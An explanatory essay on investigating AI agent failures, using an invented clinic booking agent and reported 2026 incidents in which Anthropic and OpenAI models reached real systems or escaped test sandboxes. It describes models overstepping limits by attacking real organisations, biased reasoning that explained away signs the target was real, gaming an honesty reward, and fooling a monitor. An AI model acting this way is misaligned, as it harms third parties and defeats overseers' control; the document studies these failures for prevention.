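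Keyed references work better for the two patients. If the log records that the search returned patients 1182 and 3307 and the agent chose 3307, someone with access to the patient records can identify the mistake, while a thief with only the log can't easily tell who the patients are. The log should also record which version of the patient's file the agent used. Otherwise, if an address was corrected later, a reviewer might not see that the agent had received the wrong one.

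A plain hash of a telephone number makes a poor code, because a computer can hash every possible number within minutes and look for a match. The codes should be random or depend on a secret key. They are still personal data under the GDPR if the clinic can link them back to patients.

Tiered access preserves the evidence, but someone with access could still misuse it. *Agent Flight Recorder* limits this risk by encrypting each event's contents and letting the operator disclose events individually. An investigator could open the message to Maria Santos without seeing other patients' messages.

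Deleting an old record to meet a retention limit would break a hash chain. *aiAuthZ* avoids this by calculating the chain from hashes of the contents. When the retention period ends, the software erases the encrypted contents but keeps the row, so the chain still passes the check. The remaining row proves that a decision took place and what its outcome was. If the erased content was short and predictable, such as one diagnosis out of a few thousand, somebody could still guess it by hashing every possibility. Adding a secret random value before hashing, and erasing that value too, would prevent this.

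The clinic could combine these methods by using patient numbers throughout, keeping the encrypted text of emails and model output for 30 days, and keeping an outline of each run for a year. Jenkins and colleagues suggest separate retention rules for routine data and for evidence, so the clinic could suspend deletion as soon as somebody reported a problem. If a patient complained after two months, the clinic could still show when the agent had sent a message, to whom and with what permission, but not what the patient's original email had said. That loss seems acceptable for a booking agent, but an agent that adjusted medication would need to keep more data for longer.

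### Is written reasoning evidence?

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. The clinic's record contains the sentence "The calendar shows no bookings for tomorrow, so all 40 have been cancelled", which looks like a full explanation of the mistake.

Researchers call a model's written reasoning faithful if it matches the process that produced the action. They can test this without looking inside the model. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask the same question with a hint, such as a remark that an expert prefers answer B. If the model regularly switches to the hinted answer, the hint must be influencing it. But its written reasoning often doesn't mention the hint and gives other reasons for the answer.

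So if the model doesn't mention a factor in its reasoning, that is weak evidence that the factor had no influence. The clinic had told its agent to notify patients promptly about cancellations. The model didn't mention this instruction in its reasoning, but the instruction may still have been part of why it requested the messages.

The things the reasoning does mention are better evidence, though not proof. The model wrote the sentence about the 40 cancellations before it requested the messages, so the sentence was part of the text it was working from. It may have influenced the request, but the model might have made the same request without it. Written reasoning tends to be more informative when a task is too hard for the model to solve without writing down intermediate results, which is probably not the case for comparing two lists of bookings.

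Explanations a model gives afterwards deserve less trust because they can depend heavily on the wording of the question, as Anthropic found when it asked a model whether it had authorisation.

Written reasoning can also mislead reviewers, as it misled the monitor Anthropic ran on the record of a serious incident. Qi, Li and colleagues warn in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) that explanations can make auditing easier but create too much trust if they are unfaithful. In a medical example from Khan and colleagues, an agent's oversimplified reason for rejecting a treatment misleads both the doctor and the patient.

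The clinic may not have the original reasoning, because some developers give customers only a summary. Its log should record whether it contains the original or a summary, since a summary can leave out the sentence that matters.

Pustozerova and colleagues still recommend saving the reasoning, partly because it can help identify attacks that target the reasoning process. It also gives investigators good leads. For example, the sentence about the 40 cancellations would lead an investigator to the calendar's reply, where the name of the test database shows that the list was unreliable. If the reasoning mentioned a receptionist's approval but the approval system had no record of one, the investigator should give more weight to the approval system.

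## Finding the causes of an agent's failure

The trace of the evening check at the invented clinic shows that the model requested 40 false cancellation messages in step 2. That request was the last wrong action before the harm, but the clinic can't tell from it what to repair, because nobody can correct that one step inside the model. The clinic and its suppliers can only change the conditions under which the agent next reads the calendar.

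### Testing whether a condition mattered

A contributing factor is a condition that made an incident more likely or more severe. The calendar's wrong setting was one, and so was the lack of a limit on how many patients the agent could write to at once. Root-cause analysis traces the last wrong action back to the conditions that produced it.

Investigators look for such conditions with a counterfactual test. They take the events as they happened, change one condition and ask whether the harm would still have followed. A condition C contributed to a harm H if

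P(H with C) > P(H without C),

with everything else the same.

After a plane crash, investigators can only reason about whether changing one factor would have prevented it, but with an agent they can partly test this by restarting the model from a saved point in the trace. Suppose the clinic's software firm replays the evening 50 times on a copy of the calendar, and the agent writes to patients in 45 of the replays. The firm then adds the words "Warning: test database" to the calendar's reply, and the agent writes to patients in only five of another 50 replays. The missing warning was a contributing factor, since adding it cut the rate from 90% to 10%. A single replay with the warning and one without it would have shown very little, because a model's responses vary.

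The test counts too many conditions as causes. For example, the agent would have sent no messages without electricity. Investigators therefore keep only the conditions that somebody could reasonably have changed. The test can also miss a cause if something else would have led to the same failure. If a bug in the scaffold would have emptied the list that evening anyway, correcting only the calendar would not have changed the outcome, and neither would fixing only the bug. Investigators would have to remove both to see that they mattered.

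### Asking why five times

The carmaker Toyota made a simpler method famous. Investigators ask why a problem occurred, then ask why about the answer, and continue until they have asked about five times. At the clinic this could go as follows:

1. Why did 40 patients receive false cancellations? The agent concluded that their bookings were void.
2. Why did it conclude that? The calendar returned an empty list.
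3. Why was the list empty? The calendar was connected to a test database.
4. Why was it connected to a test database? The hosting company restarted it with a wrong setting.
5. Why did nobody notice the setting? The company doesn't check settings after an update.

The hosting company starts checking its settings, and everyone is satisfied with the fix. A month later, a different fault empties the calendar and the agent sends another 40 cancellations.

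Somebody else could have answered the first question with "nothing limited the number of messages" and traced the failure to the software firm. Both answers are true, but the method follows only one. The health researcher Alan Card criticised it for this in *The problem with "5 whys"* (2017), and for assuming that the most distant cause is the best place to intervene. The fifth answer may just be where the investigators' knowledge ran out. Asking why is still a good habit, as long as people write down several answers to each question.

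### HFACS and the systems approach

Aviation uses a more structured method, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann published in 2000. It sorts causes into four levels, starting with those closest to the accident. The first level is unsafe acts, such as a pilot's skill-based error. The second is preconditions for those acts, such as bad weather. The third is unsafe supervision, such as a superior planning an inappropriate flight, and the fourth is the organisation's processes.

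The levels require investigators to look beyond the pilot. At the clinic, the unsafe act would be the agent's request for 40 messages, and the empty list would be a precondition. Nobody was supervising at six in the evening, and the clinic had no procedure for testing new software before it could write to patients.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that investigators should stop picturing accidents as chains of failures, because an accident can happen even when every part works as specified. NASA lost its Mars Polar Lander in 1999, most probably because the software registered a jolt from the unfolding legs as a touchdown and shut off the engines about 40 metres above the ground. Both the legs and the software had worked as specified.

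Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. A system has to stay within certain constraints, and an accident shows that something failed to enforce one of them. Investigators map who controls what, including managers and regulators, and what information each controller receives. They then ask why each controller's actions seemed reasonable at the time.

One constraint at the clinic is that no patient should receive a cancellation unless the clinic has cancelled the appointment. The clinic may have assumed that the software firm checked the calendar's replies, while the firm assumed that the calendar would report its own errors. Then nobody enforced the constraint, although each organisation did what it had agreed to. The five whys would probably miss this gap. A full analysis of this kind takes time and expertise that a small clinic doesn't have, but the clinic could at least list its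 most important constraints and name the person responsible for each.

### Is there ever one root cause?

Some safety researchers reject the term "root cause" because it suggests that there is only one. The physician Richard Cook argued in *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998) that serious accidents happen only when several small failures combine, none of which would be enough alone. Calling one of them the root cause is therefore arbitrary, and usually reflects a wish to blame somebody.

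Defenders of the term reply that it describes how deep an inquiry should go and doesn't limit the number of causes it may find. The third draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted by Ezell and colleagues, asks developers for "a root cause analysis" of serious incidents that covers "the factors" behind them, in the plural. The EU had not explained how to conduct such an analysis.

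The defenders are right about the definition, but people will usually give only one answer if a form has one box marked "root cause". It's better to list several contributing factors and then rank them, since nobody can repair everything at once. One sensible way to rank them is by how many other incidents each repair would prevent. Correcting the calendar's setting removes one fault, while a limit on bulk messages protects patients from any fault that makes the agent write to many of them, though not from a fault that hides three bookings.

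### Three kinds of factor

Ezell and colleagues adapt these older methods to AI agents and look for causes of three kinds.

System factors stay the same from one use of the agent to the next. They include the training data and feedback, the learning method, the developer's standing instructions and the scaffold. In April 2025, for example, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI wrote that several changes had each looked beneficial but may have caused the problem in combination.

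Contextual factors are specific to the occasion, such as a vague task, an unavailable tool or a web page that contains false information.

Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent handles the task. An agent may fail to observe something, misunderstand it, make a poor decision or carry out a good decision badly. For example, a programming agent adding payments to a website might overlook existing code, miss the fact that subscriptions need repeated charges, build its own card form instead of using a safer ready-made one, or leave out error handling. Ezell and colleagues use these categories to describe visible behaviour, without assuming that an agent thinks like a person. Cognitive errors are the closest to the harm, but they arise from system and contextual factors.

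Investigators need different records for each kind of factor. To test a system factor, they need the scaffold's logs and a history of changes to the model and scaffold. For a contextual factor, they need the user's request, the material the agent read, and the version, state and errors of each tool. The model's written reasoning and actions are the main evidence of cognitive errors, and can also help with the other two kinds of factor. Rerunning the incident requires the same model version and settings. A thorough inquiry may be impossible when a customer has an agreement under which OpenAI or Anthropic stores none of their data.

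Ezell and colleagues tried the framework on EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's office assistant, using only public information. They couldn't tell whether the model had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's request, or had distinguished them and followed them anyway. Clearer labels on outside text might help in the first case but not in the second.

The categories sometimes overlap. The receptionists at the invented clinic can't change its standing instructions, so they would count them as part of the system, while the laboratory that trained the model would count them as part of the context. Ezell and colleagues advise investigators to use whichever category best helps them find a repair. The framework produces hypotheses that investigators still have to test.

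### Six repairs for forty cancellations

At the fictional clinic, the framework suggests at least six factors.

| Kind | Possible factor | How to test it | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | The scaffold accepted any reply in the correct format | Check the scaffold's log for any test of plausibility | The software firm adds one |
| System | Training rewarded the model for finishing tasks more than for stopping | Replay the evening with other models, and ask the developer about training | The developer changes the training, or the firm changes the model |
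| Contextual | The calendar was connected to a test database | Read the database name in the calendar's reply | The hosting company checks its settings after every update |
| Contextual | The clinic's instructions didn't mention an empty calendar | Read version 12 of the instructions | The clinic adds a rule |
| Cognitive | The model overlooked the word "test" or didn't see what it meant | Replay the evening with a plainer warning | The firm rewrites the calendar's replies |
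| Cognitive | The model didn't consider asking anyone | Read its reasoning and the list of tools it had | The firm adds a tool for asking the receptionist on call |

The framework also rules out an error in execution. The agent carried out its decision correctly, with the right template and the right 40 addresses, so a better mail tool would not have helped.

Four organisations are responsible for these repairs, and each can truthfully say that the incident would not have happened if one of the others had done better. The clinic would also struggle to test the factor about training. Another model may behave differently in a replay, but the two models will differ in hundreds of ways.

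If the firm replays the evening with one repair at a time, it may find that several repairs would each have prevented the false messages. It should still make more than one, because one repair alone may not prevent the next incident.

### Can a model find the mistake?

A person can read the clinic's trace in a few minutes, but a trace with thousands of steps may take days. Researchers have therefore tried using language models to find the mistake.

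*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a dataset of failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. For each failure, human experts named the agent responsible and the decisive step, which is the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed. This applies the counterfactual test to individual steps. The researchers then asked language models to name the same agent and step from the logs. Some models received the whole log at once, some received it one step at a time, and some repeatedly chose which half of the remaining log contained the mistake.

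The best method for identifying the agent responsible for a failure was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for identifying the responsible step was right only 14.2% of the time. Some methods did worse than random guessing. Models identified the agent more accurately when they had the whole log, but identified the step more accurately when they went through the log in order.

*Abduct, Act, Predict* (West, Weng and colleagues, 2025) improved on this with counterfactual reasoning. The model has to suggest a hidden cause, propose the smallest correction and predict whether the task would then succeed. On the automatically generated systems in Who&When, it identified the step that caused the failure 47.5% of the time, compared with 16.7% for the baseline method. On the harder, hand-built systems, accuracy rose from 12.1% to 29.3%. *AgenTracer* (2025) trained a small model on failures that the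 researchers had created by planting errors in successful runs, so they knew the cause of each one. It beat much larger general models on Who&When.

These results are over a year old, and newer models may well do better. A more lasting limitation is that the task is to name one agent and one step. In the clinic's case, a perfect answer would be "the booking agent, step 2", which the trace already shows. It would leave out the hosting company's setting and the missing limit on messages, because neither is a step taken by an agent. Automated attribution is useful for deciding where to start reading a long trace.

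### Anthropic's four incidents

In the security incidents of 2026, Anthropic's models entered real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The models had to find a secret on a fictional company's computer, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that built the exercises had left the internet connection open.

Anthropic began to investigate after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident on 21 July. It started to review 141,006 test runs on 23 July and had identified three incidents by 24 July. It published its first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), on 30 July.

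In this account, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", the harness being the software that runs a test. It reasoned that models which had been told they were offline would naturally mistake real systems for part of the exercise. It also listed contributing factors: nobody had checked every route to the internet beforehand or monitored the runs live, and the instructions didn't say which systems were off limits. It was somewhat reassured that the newest of the three models had stopped by itself after recognising that its target was real.

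Anthropic revised this judgement on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) and found two faults in the models' behaviour. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify what it is already doing. The other was recklessness, in which a model keeps pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

The change came partly from a different view of what counts as evidence. In July, Anthropic had taken the models' written reasoning largely at face value. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed", and explained that it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. Separate copies of Claude Mythos 5, shown the evidence without the earlier context, judged 79% of it to come from real systems, while the model itself had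 clearly said so in about 1% of its steps.

The first review had also missed a fourth incident, from January. It relied on an AI agent to search for the relevant runs, and the agent overlooked a group that also had internet access, including the run with this incident. Anthropic found these runs in August while collecting material for an outside inquiry.

It then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and the logs of sub-agents. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, selected 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

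Finding the known cases again is a useful check but a weak one. If a search catches each such case with a probability of 80%, and independently of the others, it finds all four with probability

0.8^4 ≈ 0.41, or 41%.

So the result is consistent with a search that misses one case in five. Claude was also reviewing other Claude models' transcripts, and one of Anthropic's monitors had already accepted Mythos 5's claim that its surroundings were simulated. Still, the second search was far broader than the first, and it makes it unlikely that many incidents of this kind remain undiscovered.

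### Rerunning the incidents with edited evidence

Researchers used the counterfactual test to find out what had influenced the models. They changed some of the text in the original transcripts, then restarted the models from points within them.

| Model | What the researchers changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Added signs that the system was real | At one starting point, the model mentioned this possibility in about 88% of reruns instead of 11%, but acted outside the exercise about as often |
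| Claude Mythos 5 | Added a line stating outright that the system was on the public internet | It never continued by the original route, but in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated one |
| Internal research model | Replaced a real company's name with an invented one | It never stopped within ten actions, compared with 5.5% of reruns without the change |
| Internal research model | Started its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real | It always stopped |
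| Claude Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing that the company had existed for years | It acted against the company's system in 67% of reruns, compared with 69% before |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Added a notice that access was not permitted | The rate fell to 23%, and nearly all of these actions only read data |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Added a firmer note from the operator | It stopped completely |

The models failed for different reasons, so fixing the cause of one failure would not fix the other. Opus 4.7 wrote during the incident that its target was real but assumed it had permission, so more evidence that the target was real made no difference. Mythos 5 explained away signs that its target was real, and even when it acknowledged them, it mostly carried on.

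The 5.5% also weakens the reassurance Anthropic took in July from the internal research model, the one that had stopped by itself. Anthropic can't say whether the model would have stopped eventually. If each step gives it an independent chance of stopping, a long run will probably end at some point, but if the chances are closely linked, the model might never stop.

Two more tests suggest practical fixes. When researchers reminded Mythos 5 which systems were in scope, it stopped immediately in 90% of reruns if the reminder was the last thing in its prompt, but in only 40% if the reminder came three turns earlier. In the other test, researchers told the internal research model that it could end the task without penalty if its environment had broken down. When they restarted it from the point where its assigned target disappeared, it always gave up within four turns. The lack of an accepted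 way to quit was therefore probably a contributing factor. The clinic's evening check could likewise allow the answer "I can't tell", so that the agent doesn't have to choose between sending messages and failing.

Reruns also have weaknesses. Inserting a neutral sentence into the internal research model's reasoning raised the share of reruns in which the model stopped from 5.5% to 14%, so part of an edit's effect may not come from its content. The transcripts already contained misbehaviour, which a model may simply continue. In longer reruns, another Claude model had to invent the replies from outside systems. Other models graded most of the results. Anthropic is more confident in comparisons between versions of a test than in any single percentage.

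It also tried to read the models' internal activity. The results weakly suggested that Mythos 5 was sometimes less certain than its written statements implied, but the tools can produce false explanations. Researchers have more experience interpreting written reasoning and answers to questions, so the company still trusts these more than reruns or internal measurements. That preference is hard to defend when the suspected fault is biased reasoning, because a biased model's account of itself may also be biased.

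### Looking for the cause in training

Anthropic next searched its models' training for the origin of the biased reasoning. It found mild forms in roughly 2 to 4% of training episodes, for example when a model decided that breaking a rule was acceptable because the tests wouldn't check for it. But the rate didn't rise as training went on, though it should have if training had been rewarding the behaviour. In about 0.025% of its episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest actions on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated. These cases clustered in a few computer tasks, some of which couldn't be solved because of design flaws.

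The best evidence comes from a test of the exercises in respecting boundaries that Anthropic left out of the released version of Mythos 5. Researchers took a copy of the model from halfway through training and trained it with a broader set of these exercises. In simulated tests, scored from 1 (least biased reasoning) to 10 (most biased), the halfway copy averaged about 5.2, the released model 4.1, and the version with more exercises 2.8. Anthropic concluded that leaving the exercises out probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour. The comparison measures a general tendency, so it can't show that the extra training would have prevented the incident.

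Anthropic found no definitive root cause, and it can't explain why the problem was so severe in Mythos 5. The inquiry may be incomplete, or there may be no single cause.

The September assessment calls the configuration error the "proximate cause" of the incidents. The error passes the counterfactual test because the models could not have reached any real system without an internet connection. But a clear note from the operator would also have stopped Opus 4.7, at least in the reruns. The incidents were therefore both an operational failure and an alignment failure, although July's framing treated these as alternatives. The open connection explains how the models could reach real organisations, and their biased reasoning and recklessness help explain why they continued after reaching them. If Anthropic had repaired only the connection, the same behaviour could have caused harm through another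 gap.

### METR's inquiry

A company that investigates its own models has a stake in the findings, even when it is as candid as Anthropic was in September. Anthropic therefore signed an agreement for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate all four incidents. METR may examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who are allowed to share confidential information. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it.

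According to The Decoder, a technology news site, METR had already said that outside investigators in such an inquiry should ask whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, whether it emerged suddenly, and whether the developer's planned repairs would reliably deal with the causes. To answer these questions, investigators would have to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts and interview staff. METR thinks this could take weeks or months.

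METR's earlier inquiry at OpenAI was much shorter. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They studied how OpenAI's agents had behaved while hacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Six days may be enough to establish what happened, but it is hardly enough time to trace the agents' behaviour back through months of training.

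As of 23 November 2026, METR's list of updates contained no findings on the Anthropic incidents. The list is incomplete, however, since it omits the report on OpenAI.

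## Reporting incidents and preventing their repetition

An organisation has learned from an incident when it has changed the system so that the same failure is less likely or less harmful, and has a test that would catch the failure if it returned. Investigations and published reports help, but an organisation can produce both and still repeat the mistake.

### From forty messages to a test

Suppose a patient calls the clinic at 18:40 on the evening of the 40 false cancellations to ask why tomorrow's appointment was cancelled. The receptionist on call sees that the booking is still in the calendar, stops the agent and phones the other 39 patients. The next morning, the clinic sends the trace to its software firm.

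The firm starts with the repair that covers the most faults. The scaffold now holds any batch of more than ten messages until a receptionist approves it. The firm also turns the evening's events into a regression test, which programmers run after every change to check that an old fault hasn't come back.

1. A test program fills a copy of the calendar with 40 bookings and lets the agent save the morning's list.
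2. It empties the calendar and starts the evening check.
3. It counts the messages that arrive at a dummy mail system.
4. The agent passes if no message arrives and the receptionist receives a question about the empty calendar.

The firm should run this test on the old version first. The old agent wrote to patients in 45 of 50 replays, so it should nearly always fail. If it doesn't, something is wrong with the test.

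The firm can also test the limit without the model. A short program requests 40 messages, and the scaffold either holds them or sends them, so a single run is nearly enough. If the firm had only added a sentence to the agent's instructions, it would need many runs, because a model's responses vary. Even after 50 runs without a mistake, a failure rate of 2 or 3% would be quite possible.

The firm should also vary the test, since the next fault may return half the bookings or last week's list. It should include a day when the clinic really is closed. If the agent can't send genuine cancellations after a receptionist approves them, the repair has made the agent useless.

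Other clinics that use the same agent have no limit on batches either, so a warning could help them avoid a similar incident. But the firm has an obvious commercial reason not to send one.

### How aviation collects near misses

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but airlines had no regular way to warn each other's pilots.

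The United States then set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can report anything they think was unsafe.

1. The reporter describes the event and gives a name and telephone number.
2. Analysts with aviation experience read the report and ring the reporter if they have questions.
3. NASA returns the part of the form with the reporter's name on it, as proof of the report, and removes identifying details from the rest.
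4. If the hazard is urgent, NASA alerts somebody who can deal with it, such as an airport or a manufacturer.
5. NASA can add the anonymous report to a public database.

The aviation regulator also normally waives the fine or licence suspension for people who report an unintentional violation to NASA within ten days, if it learns of the violation from another source. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. The regulator first tried to collect the reports itself, but pilots had little reason to confide in an agency that could suspend their licences, which NASA cannot do.

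Unlike aviation, AI has no established incident reporting system that combines a neutral recipient, confidentiality and leniency. Near misses involving AI agents also often go unnoticed. A pilot usually notices flying too close to a mountain, but an agent can come close to sending a diagnosis to a stranger while nobody is watching. It is also harder to know whom to warn, because agents built on the same model can have different tools, permissions and scaffolds.

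Such a system is still worth having because AI laboratories share suppliers. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the same outside firm built the exercises in all four of Anthropic's security incidents, and that the site had earlier reported breaches at three laboratories involving one vendor. If somebody had noticed the January incident at the time and warned the firm's other customers, some of the later ones might not have happened.

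Developers also see warning signs that never harm anyone outside the company. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training for its model Claude Mythos Preview. The model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that didn't mention a reviewer, and it was adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. With a system like ASRS, other developers could have heard about this within days.

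### Public databases of AI incidents

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor are two well-known public collections of AI incidents. Both depend mainly on published accounts, so they receive few reports of near misses, which the US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) was designed to collect in aviation.

| | ASRS | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
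| Source | People who took part in the event | Submissions based on sources such as journalism | News articles in many languages |
| Who processes it | Aviation analysts | Human editors | Automated software |
| Can someone ask the reporter questions? | Yes, before NASA removes the name | Not routinely | No |
| Main strength | Near misses and first-hand detail | Carefully checked records | Wide coverage |

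Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, gives incident counts from the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor. The database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024 and fewer than 100 a year until 2022. The monitor recorded a monthly peak of 435 in January 2026, when its six-month average was 326. Its figures are higher largely because its coverage is broader.

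OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul*, an entry in the monitor, illustrates the limits of automation. It attributes intrusions into three organisations' systems to misconfigured test environments, much as Anthropic did in July before it revised its explanation. It also lists the AI system's task as "Event/anomaly detection", although the models were trying to break into computers. The entry is useful for finding press articles, but it is not a reliable source for the cause.

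### More incidents or more reports?

The number of incidents in a press-based database depends on three things:

count = runs × chance of an incident per run × share of incidents that reach the press.

The AI Incident Database's count rose by about 55% between 2024 and 2025, but we can't tell from the count alone whether the chance of an incident per run rose or fell. If people had used AI twice as much in 2025 and the press had covered the same share of incidents, the chance would have fallen by about 22%. With the same press coverage but no growth in use, it would have risen by about 55%.

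Press coverage is also uneven. Stanford HAI notes that the AI Incident Database leans towards English-language media and highly visible cases. It is likely to include a chatbot that insults people in public, but probably not a booking agent that loses three appointments in a small town.

A survey of business leaders by the AI Index and the consultancy McKinsey avoids part of this problem because its respondents are a defined group. The share of organisations reporting AI incidents was 8% in both years. Among those organisations, the share reporting three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. The survey misses incidents that organisations never noticed, and only a small part of the sample reported any. Still, its results make it harder to infer from the databases that the rate of incidents rose by 55%.

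Calculating a true incident rate requires knowing the total number of runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives that number for tests of Claude Mythos 5's hacking abilities by Britain's AI Security Institute. The model took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. But the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off, so this rate can't be applied to a booking agent.

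### Who has to report

Laws in Europe and the United States require some companies to report AI incidents, but mostly in severe cases.

| Rule | Who reports | What triggers the duty | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, to national authorities | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment | Usually 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure |
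| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, Commitment 9 | Developers of the most capable models, to the EU's AI Office | Similar harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the state's emergency office | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control, catastrophic harm, or certain dangerous deception of the developer | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
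| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers, to the state | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours |

Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Pustozerova and colleagues, but the main requirements for high-risk systems, including the logging duties, don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The postponed chapter includes the rules that define which systems are high-risk, so Article 73 probably has little practical effect before then. The code of practice is voluntary, but the AI Act separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents.

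Many deployed agents fall outside all four rules. The clinic's booking agent is probably not high-risk, and neither the clinic nor its software firm develops frontier models. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database did serious damage, but programming agents aren't normally high-risk either. Even SB 53 probably didn't require Anthropic to report its four security incidents, since nobody was killed or injured and the company found no attempt to deceive it.

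Article 73 also applies only once harm has occurred. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that an attacker's ability to take over an agent is not enough to trigger it. EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft's office assistant, would not have counted because Microsoft knew of no real attack. The article therefore leaves out some of the cases most useful for preventing future incidents.

Other laws fill part of the gap. The clinic sent one Maria Santos's details to the other, so the GDPR requires it to tell the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. The 40 false cancellations probably wouldn't count as a breach, since each message went to the right patient.

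The Next Web observes that the deadlines in Europe's reporting duties start only when a company becomes aware of an incident. A company that searches its logs carefully will therefore have more to report than one that never looks, so a reporting duty works much better when combined with a duty to monitor.

### A report form for agents

Existing forms for AI incidents were mostly designed for systems that receive one input and return one output. The list of 17 elements that Pustozerova and colleagues drew up with 23 experts is meant for reports on compromised agents. It adds three main kinds of information to the framework by Ezell and colleagues:

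- what the agent read from and wrote to its memory, which can reveal tampering;
- who delegated the task, whose identity the agent used for each tool call, and which parts of the system trusted each other, which can reveal where a breach began;
- which agents took part, what they sent each other and under which protocols, since a failure can arise between agents that each work correctly.

If an attacker had planted a false instruction in the clinic agent's memory in January, an ordinary report in August might contain only the prompt and the harmful message. With the added fields, the report would also show when and from where the instruction entered the memory. Other clinics could then search their own agents' memories for the same instruction.

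But such detailed reports also create risks. An attacker who knows what a report contains can design an attack that leaves no trace in it. An attacker could also cause an incident at a company in the hope that the compulsory report will disclose trade secrets. If agents write or analyse the reports, an attacker can try to manipulate the agents into including confidential data.

Publishing only totals or averages doesn't fully solve this. Suppose an authority publishes the average number of patients affected once five clinics have reported the same kind of breach. A competitor files four false reports of ten patients each, a real clinic files the fifth, and the authority publishes an average of 62. The competitor can multiply 62 by five to get 310 patients, then subtract the 40 it invented to learn that the real clinic's breach affected 270.

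Pustozerova and colleagues suggest that standardised reports use categories instead of free text, with each category broad enough to contain several cases. They also suggest different levels of detail for the public, for researchers who need to reproduce an incident, and for courts. This seems right, but if the empty calendar were reported only under a category as broad as "tool failure", another clinic could learn nothing from it. The authority could publish the category and send the details confidentially to organisations that use the same software.

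The researchers don't specify which fields should be compulsory. A small clinic won't fill in 17 fields for every near miss, so it would be sensible to ask for a short first report and request the other fields only for serious or unusual cases.

### What Anthropic repaired

Anthropic's response to its security incidents is the best-documented attempt by an AI developer to learn from agent failures. On 31 August 2026, Anthropic admitted that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. When that configuration was wrong, little else prevented the models from reaching real companies.

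The company had started a large security drive in April and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It says it overlooked evaluations in this work, especially those run by outside firms. It had monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but it usually reviewed only a sample of the transcripts afterwards.

In August the company added several safeguards. It paused hacking tests of unreleased models by outside testers, and briefly paused its own. It built a classifier that monitors for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. If the classifier finds either, it blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also moved its riskiest internal tests to stronger sandboxes and had models try to break out of them, so that it could fix the weaknesses they found.

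Outside firms that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards must now commit to similar practices. By default, the test environment may connect only to the model, and someone must verify this before each evaluation. The firm should also have the model try to escape under close supervision, state which systems are in scope, and monitor every run live.

Anthropic then tested whether its safeguards would have stopped the earlier incidents. The new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. The safeguards for autonomous actions in products such as Claude Code would have blocked two of the three main incidents. The new offline monitors missed the incident involving Mythos 5.

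This is a regression test, though an easy one, because the company already knew about the incidents when it built the monitors. The fix to the models themselves is less complete. Anthropic's pre-release checks can now detect the failure, but its newer models still took severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs.

Britain's AI Security Institute made a simpler change after its own incident. Anthropic reports that the institute's hacking tests no longer include open internet access as standard.

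### Failures that came back or went unnoticed

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Two months later, one of its agents in training got online through a gap in the network restrictions. The two escapes used different weaknesses, so a test for the first might not have caught the second. But both broke the rule that an agent in a closed environment must stay offline. By that standard the incident was repeated, and OpenAI's July repairs were too narrow or unfinished, though its monitoring detected the second escape within minutes.

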